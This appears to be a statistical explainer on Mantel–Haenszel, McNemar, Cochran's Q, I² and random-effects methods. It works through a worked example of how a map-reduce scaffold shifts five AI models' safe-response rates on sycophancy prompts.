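Glimm (2026), in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect*, makes the connection to averages explicit. The sum inside the test (the 5.4 extra safe responses above) can be rewritten as a weighted sum of risk differences:

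$$\sum_i \frac{n_{1i}\, n_{0i}}{n_i}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the Mantel–Haenszel risk difference, which is +0.4 percentage points for the five models. The test measures how far this average is from zero relative to its standard error. It doesn't require the models to have a common odds ratio, although textbooks present it as a test of one.

Mantel and Haenszel's test is valid for the strong null, meaning it rarely gives a false positive when no model has changed. But if the models move in opposite directions and the weighted average is zero, collecting more data does not give the test more power to detect the changes, because its numerator stays centered on zero.

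Glimm gives an extreme example with four equally large strata. The response rate is 30% in every control group. Under treatment it rises to 55% in two strata and falls to 5% in the other two. The strong null is far from true in every stratum, but with equal numbers in the two arms, the test rejects it only 5% of the time in large samples, the same rate as if the treatment did nothing.

Glimm's calculation treats the size of each stratum as random, as it is when patients enrol in a trial. An evaluator normally fixes the number of prompts per model. Fixing the number removes a source of variation that the test still allows for, so the rejection rate in the same example drops to about 4%. The test then rejects slightly less often when there is a problem than when there is none.

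A test that squares each model's deviation before adding them up gives a very different result. The squared deviations divided by their variances are 1.0 for GPT-5.2, 29.2 for Opus, 2.0 for DeepSeek, 0.2 for Mistral and 54.4 for Llama, which sum to 86.8. Under the strong null, with independent responses, this sum would average about 5, and the probability of a value this large is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The same counts give p = 0.74 when the deviations are added before squaring. Tests of homogeneity also sum squared deviations, but they measure them from the average effect rather than from zero.

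The Mantel–Haenszel test is designed for effects that mostly point the same way, and it detects them well. If map-reduce had lowered every model's safe rate by 4 points, only Llama would have shown a significant change on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but the combined statistic would have been about 10, with p ≈ 0.002. Rice and colleagues note that when the effects are similar, testing the average comes close to the best possible power against the strong null. However, it is a mistake to treat a failure to reject as evidence for the strong null.

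### Why equal allocation matters

Allocation means how a stratum's observations are split between the two conditions. It affects the test in two ways.

If the split between direct and map-reduce responses is the same for every model, the weights $n_1n_0/n$ are proportional to the number of responses from each model, and the test concerns the ordinary average over all the responses. If the split differs between models, those with more even splits get more weight per response. A model with 900 direct responses and 100 map-reduce responses gets a weight of 90, while one with 500 of each gets 250, although both have 1,000 responses. The strong-null test remains valid, but it no longer concerns the ordinary average.

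Even a constant split can distort the p-value for the weak null if it isn't 50:50. The test estimates the variance by merging the two conditions within each stratum. When the conditions are equal in size, this doesn't distort the p-value in Glimm's setting, whatever the pattern of effects. When they are unequal, the error depends on which condition has the more variable responses. In Glimm's extreme example, a test that should reject 5% of the time rejects about 2.5% of the time when a tenth of the patients receive the treatment and 8.7% when nine tenths do.

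Those effects are unusually large, and the split is unusually uneven. In Glimm's simulations of more realistic trials, with 1:1 or 2:1 allocation, the one-sided error rate stayed between 2.30% and 2.62% against a target of 2.5%. The five-model table avoids this problem because only GPT-5.2 has different sample sizes in the two conditions, and the difference is slight. The problem could matter more for an evaluator who reuses a large set of existing direct responses and pays for only a few scaffolded runs.

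### Two readings of "fixed effect"

Software and papers often label a Mantel–Haenszel result "fixed effect" or "fixed effects". Rice and colleagues use the final "s" to distinguish the label's two meanings.

The common-effect assumption is that every stratum estimates the same true effect. Under this assumption, the pooled odds ratio of 1.02 would be the best estimate of map-reduce's effect on each of the five models, and the differences between them would be noise. The assumption is untenable for the five-model table because, with 500 responses in each cell, noise does not turn a common odds ratio of 1.02 into 0.49 for one model and 3.43 for another.

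Under the plural reading, each stratum has its own fixed effect, and the result is an average over these strata only. Rice and colleagues argue that this average is well defined even when the effects differ. They recommend that analysts stop using homogeneity tests to decide whether to calculate it, and instead ask whether it answers a relevant question.

The argument is correct about estimation. The calculation of 1.02 did not require the models to agree, and the interval of 0.91 to 1.15 is about right for this weighted average, setting aside the paired prompts. Disagreement between the models does not make the average wrong if someone wants to know the average.

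It is hard to find a question that this average answers. Rice and colleagues describe it as the effect in a population that merges the populations of the separate studies. That can make sense with patients, because a large study may represent a large group of people. But it can fail even then, as in their example of trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack. Several small trials suggested a benefit, but two very large ones, with 58,050 and 6,213 patients, found none. The average is useful only if the merged group resembles the patients a doctor cares about.

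The merged population is harder to defend with AI models. Gringras gave each model the same 500 prompts to keep the experiment tidy, so each model's one-fifth share of the data doesn't reflect its share of real users, let alone of those who use it through a map-reduce scaffold. Most developers will deploy one of the models, and the average over all five isn't the effect on any user of that product.

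Stevens makes a related criticism of the fixed effects (plural) method in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects, and fixed effects approaches*. The method estimates a quantity that depends on the variances of whichever studies the reviewers happened to find, so nobody can fully specify that quantity in advance. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio has a similar problem because its weights include the safe rates, which the evaluator learns only by running the evaluation.

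The plural reading also gives no basis for predicting the effect in a sixth model. Rice and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such a prediction requires an assumption connecting the new effect to the old ones. Random-effects models supply such an assumption. *What am I missing* (2017), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, goes further and argues that people try to make sense of varying effects as fixed because they are reluctant to use prior information about how much effects vary.

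The biggest problem for safety work is that people can easily justify the calculation with the plural reading, which allows effects to differ across models, and then draw a conclusion that only the singular reading could support. For example, "The average effect across these five models was close to zero" can be true even if the effects differ, but "Map-reduce does not affect sycophancy" requires homogeneity, or at least separate evidence that each model's effect is small.

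Official guidance is more cautious than the plural reading requires. *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration endorses these methods for estimating an effect that the analyst assumes to be constant across subgroups. The software doesn't enforce that assumption. An example in metafor's documentation combines 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine into an odds ratio of 0.62 (interval 0.57 to 0.68), although the same output includes a test that strongly rejects a common effect.

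### Odds ratios are not collapsible

Odds ratios are also not collapsible, which would be a problem even if all the models agreed. A measure is collapsible if the overall effect is a weighted average of the effects within strata whenever both conditions have the same mix of strata. Risk differences have this property but odds ratios don't, so two models that each have an odds ratio of 9 can have an odds ratio of 5.4 when their counts are added up.

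Schnuerch and colleagues note that the overall odds ratio tends to be closer to 1 than the odds ratio within strata when the strata differ in their base rates. Gringras's main result shows the same shift. The regression, which adjusts for model and benchmark, gave an odds ratio of 0.64 for map-reduce over all four benchmarks, while the raw safe rates of 75.9% and 68.6% imply an odds ratio of 0.69. Every model received the same prompts in both conditions, so the raw comparison is nearly balanced and the gap is not evidence of Simpson's paradox. Both odds ratios are correct, but the first compares the conditions within each model and benchmark, and the second compares them across the pooled data.

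Non-collapsibility isn't visible in the five sycophancy results, because adding up the counts gives the same odds ratio as the Mantel–Haenszel method, 1.02. It makes little difference when the average effect is close to zero.

This is a good reason to report the Mantel–Haenszel risk difference as well, or instead. Its weights are $n_1n_0/n$, which don't depend on the base rates, so they are predictable and, in this table, almost equal. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (2024) proves that it estimates a weighted average of the strata's risk differences without assuming that they are equal. The odds ratio and the risk difference always agree about direction, since the odds ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the sum of $ad/n$ exceeds the sum of $bc/n$, and the difference between those sums is the numerator of the risk difference. Switching to the risk difference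 does not stop opposite effects from cancelling.

### The same prompts in both conditions

The direct and map-reduce responses are matched pairs, but all the calculations so far treat them as independent samples. Some prompts are easier to answer safely than others, so a model that was safe on a prompt in one condition is usually more likely to be safe on it in the other.

For a paired comparison, the useful counts are the prompts on which the model changed. Let x be the number that went from unsafe to safe and y the number that went from safe to unsafe, out of m pairs. The risk difference is (x – y)/m, and its standard error is

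$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{x + y - \frac{(x-y)^2}{m}}$$

Prompts with the same outcome in both conditions add nothing to x or y. The more consistent the model is, the smaller the standard error, and the more the independent formula overstates it.

Gringras reports these changes for the five models together, in two groups totaling 2,473 pairs. The answer became safe in 336 pairs and unsafe in 330, so more than a quarter of the answers changed, for a net gain of six safe answers. The paired standard error is about 1.0 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 from the independent formula, which makes the near-zero average look even more convincing.

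McNemar's test is the standard paired test for safe-or-unsafe results:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(x-y)^2}{x+y}$$

For all five models together, McNemar's statistic is 36/666, or 0.05 (p ≈ 0.82). McNemar's test is equivalent to the Mantel–Haenszel test with each model–prompt pair as its own stratum of two responses. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio for these strata is the ratio of the two discordant counts, x/y, which here is 336/330, or 1.02. Pairing corrects the standard error, but effects in opposite directions still cancel across models, so the test is more informative when run on each model separately.

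The published percentages limit what x and y can be for each model, though they don't give the exact values. Opus had 245 safe answers when called directly and 161 under map-reduce, so at most 161 prompts became safe and 245 became unsafe. In this worst case, McNemar's statistic is 84²/406, or 17.4, with p ≈ 0.00003. The worst case for Llama is 149 prompts becoming safe and 55 becoming unsafe, which gives 43.3 and p < 10⁻¹⁰. Both shifts are therefore significant for any possible x and y.

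DeepSeek's result is less clear. Its fall of 4.2 points has a p-value of 0.16 if the two conditions are independent. If DeepSeek changed its answers between conditions as often as the five models did on average, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.07. If it changed fewer than 115 of the 500 answers, the fall would be significant at the 5% level. Someone with the raw data could easily check how many it changed.

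Conditional logistic regression extends the same approach to more complicated designs. It gives each model–prompt pair its own baseline odds, but eliminates those baselines from the calculation instead of estimating hundreds of them. With two conditions and no other variables, it gives the odds ratio x/y. It can handle all four of Gringras's conditions at once, and adding an interaction term lets each model have its own effect. Without that term, it produces a single odds ratio for all the models, which has the same weakness as the Mantel–Haenszel summary.

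The paired odds ratio can differ a lot from the ordinary one because odds ratios are not collapsible. Suppose 30 of Opus's answers changed from unsafe to safe and 114 changed from safe to unsafe, which would fit the published totals. The paired odds ratio would be 30/114, or 0.26, while the ordinary odds ratio from the same responses is 0.49. The paired ratio describes the change in odds on a given prompt, and the ordinary ratio describes the change in odds across the whole set. Comparing odds ratios between studies therefore requires checking which kind each study used. The risk difference avoids this problem because it is –16.8 points either way.

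The five models answered the same 500 prompts, so a prompt that the scaffold garbles for one model may well be garbled for the others. Gringras points out that McNemar's test on the combined pairs ignores this dependence. Clustering the standard errors by prompt, as in the study's main regression, accounts for it, as does a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, keeping all the models' answers to each one together.

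## Q and I²: how much of the spread is more than noise

Cochran's Q tests whether the models' effects differ from their average by more than sampling noise would normally explain. It squares the deviations before adding them up, so opposite effects don't cancel as they do in the Mantel–Haenszel test. I² converts Q into a percentage that estimates how much of the spread is more than noise.

### Cochran's Q

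The calculation needs each model's effect, $\hat\theta_i$ (here its log odds ratio), and the standard error of that effect, $s_i$. The analyst averages the effects with weights of $1/s_i^2$ to get $\bar\theta$. Each model's distance from that average is then divided by its standard error and squared, and the results are added up:

$$Q = \sum_i \left(\frac{\hat\theta_i - \bar\theta}{s_i}\right)^2$$

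For the five-model table, the weighted average of the log odds ratios is 0.002, an odds ratio of 1.00.

| Model | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | –0.70 | 0.13 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | –0.19 | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| Llama 4 | 1.23 | 0.17 | 50.6 |
| Total | | | 82.9 |

If map-reduce had the same true effect on every model, Q would average about 4 from noise alone, which is the number of models minus one. We subtract one because the average effect is estimated from the same data. With large samples, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. The probability of a value as large as 82.9 would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

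Gringras's interaction test covered all three scaffolds together, but this Q, calculated from the published percentages, shows that the effect of map-reduce alone differs across models. The calculation doesn't account for the matching of prompts, so Q is probably too low.

Machine learning researchers also use the name Cochran's Q for a different test. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes it as an extension of McNemar's test that checks whether three or more classifiers are equally accurate on the same examples. A large value in this test means that the models' scores differ, but it doesn't show whether a change affected the models differently.

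### The Breslow–Day and Tarone tests

The Breslow–Day test does the same job for analysts who use the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio. It starts from the pooled odds ratio, $\hat\psi$, and works out how many safe responses each model would have given under map-reduce if that ratio applied to it. Let $t$ be a model's total number of safe responses, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ its numbers of responses under map-reduce and in the direct condition. The expected count $E$ is the solution of

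$$\frac{E\,(n_0 - t + E)}{(t - E)(n_1 - E)} = \hat\psi$$

With the pooled odds ratio of 1.02, we would expect 204.2 safe responses from Opus and 102.8 from Llama, but they gave 161 and 149. Squaring the difference between each model's observed and expected counts, dividing by its variance and summing over the models gives 86.8, again on 4 degrees of freedom.

The Breslow–Day statistic is slightly too large because the Mantel–Haenszel estimate is not fully efficient, so Tarone's version subtracts a small correction. For the five models, the correction is less than 0.001. *An accurate test for homogeneity of odds ratios based on Cochran's Q-statistic* (Kulinskaya and Dollinger, 2015) also found the two versions virtually equivalent in simulations. In Python, statsmodels' *StratifiedTable.test_equal_odds* runs the Breslow–Day test, with Tarone's adjustment as an option.

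The choice between Q and Breslow–Day matters more in small studies, especially when safe rates are close to 0% or 100%. The chi-squared distribution then approximates Q poorly, and the test rejects too rarely. In one of Kulinskaya and Dollinger's simulations, each study had 45 people per arm and an event rate of 10% in both arms. The Q test, which should have given false alarms 5% of the time, gave them less than 1% of the time and also missed more real differences. They recommend Breslow–Day for routine use, though it too can fail when events are very rare. Either test could therefore be unreliable in a small pilot on a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests.

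### From Q to I²

Q is hard to compare between studies because it grows with the number of models. I² compares it with the value expected from noise, where df stands for the degrees of freedom:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - \text{df}}{Q}$$

If Q is smaller than df, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts replace with zero. For the five models, I² is (82.9 – 4)/82.9, or 95%. Roughly speaking, 95% of the variation between the five estimates reflects real differences rather than noise.

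Higgins and Thompson proposed I² in 2002 because they wanted a measure that did not depend on the number of studies or the units of the effect, according to *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025). A 2003 *BMJ* paper promoting I² has more than 60,000 citations, and *Nature* ranked it the twentieth most cited paper of the century.

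I² works well for comparing Gringras's three scaffolds because the models and prompts are the same each time, so the noise is about the same. These figures are again calculated from the published sycophancy percentages.

| Scaffold | Smallest and largest effect | Q | p | I² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent | –0.4 and +4.6 pp | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0% (0 to 72%) |
| ReAct | –2.2 and +6.8 pp | 5.8 | 0.21 | 31% (0 to 79%) |
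| Map-reduce | –16.8 and +18.8 pp | 82.9 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 95% (92 to 97%) |

The intervals for the first two scaffolds cover most of the scale, so an I² of 0% is weak evidence of agreement. The interval can still be wide with ten studies. StatsDirect's *Mantel-Haenszel Test and Odds Ratio Meta-analysis* gives an example of ten studies of smoking and lung cancer with an I² of 0% and an interval of 0 to 51.7%.

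With few models, I² can also be too high. If five models all had the same true effect, I² would still average about 14%, because negative values are set to zero and so can't offset the positive ones. It would exceed 50% in about 9% of studies.

The result also depends on the measure of effect. This hardly matters for the five models, since risk differences give an I² of 95.5%. But *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* reports that I² was zero on the log odds ratio scale in 2,084 medical meta-analyses, 54% of those with yes-or-no outcomes, and could be considerably higher with risk differences or relative risks. The result also depends on how the variances are estimated. Higgins and López-López applied several methods to 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and got I² values from 47% to 94%.

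### Direction

I² does not indicate which way the effects point. Here are two invented sets of five risk differences, each with a standard error of 3 pp, about what 500 prompts per condition would give.

| | Risk differences (pp) | Average | Q | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | –30, –24, –18, –12, –6 | –18 | 40 | 90% |
| Split | –12, –6, 0, +6, +12 | 0 | 40 | 90% |

The second set is the first with 18 points added to every effect. This also raises the average by 18 points, so each effect stays the same distance from the average, and Q and I² don't change.

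A developer would need to react very differently to these two sets of results. In the first, the change made every model less safe, and only the size of the harm is in question. In the second, it helped two models and harmed two others, so the average of zero is right for only one of the five. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, likewise note that an I² of 90% for medical treatments can occur whether the effects are all beneficial or range from beneficial to harmful.

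Like Gringras's interaction test, a significant Q therefore can't establish a qualitative interaction.

### Size

I² also doesn't measure how large the differences are. The next table uses the same safe rates as the five-model table and changes only the number of prompts per cell.

| Prompts per cell | Q | p | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 0% |
| 50 | 8.3 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 500 (actual) | 82.9 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 95% |
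| 5,000 | 829 | practically 0 | 99.5% |

The models' effects are the same in every row, but with 20 prompts an analyst would report no detectable heterogeneity.

This arithmetic holds the estimates fixed, so it doesn't predict what would happen if someone repeated the study with larger samples. *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2008) points out that real estimates would move closer to the true effects as samples grew. The paper therefore simulates new results for larger versions of 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, keeping the variance of the true effects the same. I² was 19% in the original trials, and 29%, 85% and 96% with trials 4, 16 and 64 times as large.

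The reason is clearer if I² is written in terms of variances:

$$I^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects and σ² is the typical noise variance of one model's estimate. Adding prompts reduces σ² but does not change τ², so I² approaches 100% whenever the true effects differ at all.

Rearranging the formula shows how much models must differ to produce a given I². For an I² of 75%, the standard deviation of the true effects must be about 1.7 times the standard error. This table assumes safe rates near 50%.

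| Prompts per condition | Standard error of one model's effect | Spread of true effects that gives an I² of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 pp | 17 pp |
| 500 | 3.2 pp | 5.5 pp |
| 5,000 | 1.0 pp | 1.7 pp |
| 50,000 | 0.3 pp | 0.5 pp |

This is a bigger problem for AI evaluations than for clinical trials. Recruiting patients is expensive, but an evaluator can often run thousands more prompts for little money, so I² depends partly on the budget. In a large automated benchmark, I² can indicate "high heterogeneity" between models whose true effects differ by a point or two, which few developers would care about. But in a pilot with 50 prompts, it can indicate "moderate heterogeneity", or none, when one model has become much less safe.

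Very large medical surveys pose a similar problem. Higgins and López-López cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence, the share of people with a condition, in which the median I² was 96.9%. The median for trials with yes-or-no outcomes was 22%. The surveys were often so precise that even trivial differences in prevalence could produce a very high I². Safe rates are also shares, and the five models' direct safe rates have an I² of about 99%.

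### The dispute over "low", "moderate" and "high"

Many researchers attach labels to I². Higgins and Thompson suggested in 2002 that "mild" heterogeneity might account for less than 30% of the variability and "notable" heterogeneity for substantially more than 50%. The 2003 *BMJ* paper tentatively called values of 25%, 50% and 75% low, moderate and high. In 2008, Cochrane's handbook replaced these with ranges that overlap:

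| I² | Cochrane's description |
|---|---|
| 0–40% | Might not be important |
| 30–60% | May represent moderate heterogeneity |
| 50–90% | May represent substantial heterogeneity |
| 75–100% | Considerable heterogeneity |

Higgins and López-López say that the 2002 figures were based informally on the values at which Q becomes significant in meta-analyses of about 10 to 30 studies. The arithmetic supports this, since Q becomes significant at the 5% level when I² reaches 47% with ten studies and 32% with thirty. With five models, I² must reach 58%, so a study of five models can have "moderate" heterogeneity that is not statistically significant.

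The main objection to the labels is that they seem to describe how much effects vary. In a well-known 2017 paper, Borenstein, Higgins (one of the inventors of I²), Hedges and Rothstein argued that I² is not an absolute measure of heterogeneity. Rücker and colleagues argue that the decision to pool should depend on whether the differences matter in practice. τ² can help to show this because it doesn't grow with sample size.

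Reviews published in 2026 mostly agree on how to interpret I². Brini and Leung advise authors to report I² without calling it low, medium or high. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* finds no theoretical justification for fixed thresholds such as 50%. Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta‐Analysis*, want researchers to read I² alongside τ and prediction intervals, which are in the same units as the effect.

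Martí‐Carvajal and Streiner (2026), in *Reinterpreting I2 Thresholds*, object that the bands overlap, so one value can have two labels. This criticism is weaker because the ranges they quote are not the ones in the table above, and Cochrane made its ranges overlap on purpose so that people wouldn't treat them as sharp cutoffs. Their more useful criticism is that the same I² can mean different things for deaths and for quality of life. Similarly, an evaluator might worry more about a given amount of disagreement among results on help with weapons than about the same amount on flattery.

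Higgins and López-López defend I² as a measure of inconsistency, or how far the results conflict after accounting for noise. On a chart of the models' confidence intervals, a high I² means the intervals overlap poorly, whatever the numbers on the axis. They argue that I² should depend on precision, and that it is a mistake to read it as a measure of how much effects vary. They reject using thresholds to decide whether or how to combine results, and recommend reporting I² with a confidence interval or a p-value from Q.

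The two sides agree about the mathematics and nearly all the advice. They differ mainly on whether I² is useful enough to keep even though people often misread it. For safety evaluations, the critics have the better case, because a developer usually needs to know how many points a model's safe rate might move, and I² doesn't measure that. I² is still useful for comparisons like the one between the three scaffolds, where the precision hardly changes.

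### When the test finds nothing

With few models, the Q test often misses real differences between their effects. Suppose the true effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so that about a third of models gain or lose more than 10 points. If an evaluator uses 50 prompts per condition, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 10 points. Q would then be significant at the 5% level in only 31% of studies with five models, 49% with ten and 72% with twenty.

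A small study could easily miss even the large differences in the five-model table. If the true effects matched those Gringras observed, a new study of the same models with 50 prompts per cell would get a significant Q only about 60% of the time.

Most medical meta-analyses are small too. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites surveys in which the median number of studies was seven, six or three, and says that Q is not very informative with so few. Unequal sample sizes also reduced the power of all three tests, including Breslow–Day, in the simulations in *Comparison of three tests of homogeneity of odds ratios in multicenter trials*, when the total number of patients was the same.

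Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend reading a non-significant Q as "not detectable" rather than "absent". Analysts sometimes pool results because the test was non-significant, then apply the pooled effect to every model. Doing so requires evidence that the differences are small, which a test with little power can't provide.

The Q for the ReAct results is not significant, but that does not rule out a real gain for DeepSeek. Its gain of 6.8 pp has a 95% interval of about +0.8 to +12.8 pp if the two conditions are treated as independent. The gain could well be partly luck, since it is the largest of five effects.

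## Random-effects models, τ² and prediction intervals

Random-effects analysis treats the tested models as a sample from a wider population of models. It estimates how much the effect of a change varies across that population and what effect to expect in an untested model.

### The two layers

The analysis assumes that each AI model has its own true effect, $\theta_i$, which comes from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The evaluator's estimate then adds sampling noise, whose variance $v_i$ is the squared standard error:

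$$\hat\theta_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\theta_i) = \tau^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_i) = v_i$$

The square root, τ, is the standard deviation of the true effects.

A random-effects model estimates the mean of a population of effects, rather than one effect that all the studies share (*Bias-aware meta-analysis*, 2026). The true effects must be independent and have the same mean and variance. They don't have to be normally distributed for the mean to make sense, but some of the calculations below do require normality.

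An estimate's total variance around μ is $v_i + \tau^2$, so the weights are

$$w_i^* = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i^*\hat\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i^*}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^*}}$$

The random-effects weights are the ordinary precision weights when τ² is zero, and they are nearly the same for every model when τ² is much larger than the sampling noise.

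### Estimating τ²

The best-known method, which DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986, starts from Cochran's Q. With $k$ models and precision weights $w_i = 1/v_i$, the expected value of Q is

$$E[Q] = (k-1) + \tau^2\left(\sum_i w_i - \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Putting the observed Q in place of its expected value and solving for τ² gives

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum_i w_i - \sum_i w_i^2 / \sum_i w_i}$$

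with negative results set to zero. For the log odds ratios in the five-model table, Q is 82.9, the weights sum to 261.1 and their squares sum to 14,097. The denominator is therefore 261.1 – 54.0, or 207.1, and τ² is 78.9/207.1, or 0.381. That makes τ about 0.62.

*Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), a climate paper, names one other estimator, the Paule–Mandel method, as equally prominent. This method finds the τ² at which Q, recalculated with the weights $1/(v_i+\tau^2)$, equals $k-1$. Many analysts now prefer restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the τ² that best fits the results under a normal distribution, while accounting for the mean being estimated from the same data. Both methods give a τ of about 0.69 here.

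That gap is small compared with the uncertainty from having only five models. If the true effects are normally distributed, Q recalculated at the correct τ² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the values of τ² that give a plausible Q form a confidence interval. For the five models, the 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.40 to 2.0. Even the lower end means large differences between models, and the high upper end mostly reflects a lack of data.

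### The five models again

| Calculation | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Precision weights, common effect | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.13 |
| Random effects | 1.10 | 0.63 to 1.92 |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp | 1.10 | 0.46 to 2.65 |
| Prediction for a new model | | 0.13 to 9.6 |

These figures use the DerSimonian–Laird τ². The mean rises from 1.00 to 1.10 because Llama's share of the weight rises from 12.8% to 19.5%, almost equal to each of the other four shares.

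The standard error of the mean is 0.28 on the log scale, compared with 0.06 under the common-effect assumption. Most of the 0.28 comes from differences in the effect between models. With unlimited prompts and the same τ, the standard error would still be about 0.276, so evaluators need to test more models to get a more precise mean.

The interval widens because the variance now includes τ², not because the weights change. *Bias-aware meta-analysis* notes that an analyst can keep the precision weights and enlarge the variance to allow for τ². For the five models, this gives an odds ratio of 1.00 with an interval of 0.57 to 1.76.

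The ordinary random-effects interval is still too narrow when there are few models, because it treats the estimate of τ² as if it were exact. The Hartung–Knapp adjustment multiplies the squared standard error by

$$q = \frac{\sum_i w_i^*(\hat\theta_i - \hat\mu)^2}{k-1}$$

and takes its multiplier from a t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With five models, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes this approach as more robust than the conventional one, especially with few studies. It also makes the choice of τ² estimator less important. With REML, the interval is 0.46 to 2.66, practically the same as with DerSimonian–Laird.

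Occasionally q is below 1, and the adjustment then shrinks the standard error, as it does for the five models' risk differences, where q is 0.89. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) uses a modified version that keeps q at 1 or above.

### Predicting the next model

A confidence interval for μ is about the average of the population. Someone choosing a sixth model needs a range for that model's own effect, which is what a prediction interval tries to give. Seehra, Stonehouse-Smith and Pandis (2021), in *Prediction intervals reporting in orthodontic meta-analyses*, give the usual formula:

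$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

With five models there are 3 degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 3.18. The prediction interval for the odds ratio is 0.13 to 9.6, or about 0.10 to 12 with REML. If a new model answered 33.8% of the sycophancy prompts safely when called directly, the first interval would imply a safe-answer rate between 6% and 83% under map-reduce.

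The same calculation with risk differences gives a mean of +0.5 pp, a τ of 13.4 pp and a prediction interval of –46 to +47 pp. The τ is probably the most useful of these numbers for a developer, because it means a typical model's safe rate might move by 13 points in either direction even though the average hardly moves.

If μ and τ were exactly as estimated, 95% of models would have odds ratios between 0.33 and 3.70. The rest of the prediction interval's width comes from estimating μ and τ from only five models, so the interval doesn't show that map-reduce multiplies some models' odds of a safe answer by nine.

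Even when the mean effect in a meta-analysis is statistically significant, the prediction interval often includes the null value. Seehra and colleagues obtained prediction intervals for 95 meta-analyses in orthodontics. The mean effect was statistically significant in 66, but the prediction interval included the null value in 60 of those. They also cite an assessment of 479 statistically significant meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews, in which 72.4% of the prediction intervals allowed for no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

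Small numbers of trials explain some of this. With three trials, the fewest the formula allows, the multiplier is 12.7, and the interval will include zero almost regardless of how well the trials agree. Seehra and colleagues also go too far when they take such an interval to mean that we should expect no difference in a similar future study. The expected effect is still the mean, and the interval only shows that the new effect might be absent or reversed.

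### The share of models on each side of zero

Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2019 that meta-analyses of varied effects should report the estimated share of true effects beyond some threshold $c$. If the effects are normally distributed, the share above it is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c-\hat\mu}{\hat\tau}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $c$ at zero, the five models give Φ(0.098/0.617), or 56%. So the estimate is that map-reduce would make 56% of models less sycophantic and 44% more so.

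Setting the threshold away from zero avoids counting trivial effects. On the same fit, 42% of models would have an odds ratio above 1.25, and 30% would have one below 0.8, which means they would get noticeably worse. Readers couldn't tell this from the mean odds ratio of 1.10 alone.

The 56% is very uncertain, though. Moving the mean to either end of the Hartung–Knapp interval, with τ unchanged, gives 10% or 94%. A normal distribution puts some effects on both sides of zero whatever its mean, so the formula can't prove that opposite effects exist.

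Counting the signs of the estimates is a simpler alternative. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) did this for up to 126 configurations of AI coding agents, each pairing a language model with a scaffold. It measured how strongly the agents' habits were associated with solving a task, on a scale from –1 to 1. Running tests after editing code had an average association of +0.017, with 50 configurations positive and 33 negative. Shorter runs had an average association of +0.153, with 93 of 103 configurations positive.

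The counts make the difference between these two results obvious, and they don't assume a normal distribution. But noise affects them too, so if a habit had no effect in any configuration, about half the estimates would still be positive. The paper calls its averages random-effects estimates, but the weights in its formula leave out τ², so they are ordinary precision weights.

### The mean still hides the split

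Suppose a safety report gives only the random-effects result for the five models, an odds ratio of 1.10 (95% interval 0.63 to 1.92, p = 0.73). The p-value is almost the same as the 0.74 from the Mantel–Haenszel test. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty about other models, but most readers would probably take it to mean that the study was too small.

Readers who saw only the pooled interval could not tell whether the study needed more prompts or had already found that two models changed a great deal in opposite directions. A study of five models with exactly the same true effect, and about 22 prompts per condition, would give roughly the same interval. Reporting τ or the prediction interval distinguishes the two cases, because τ in the small study would be zero apart from estimation error.

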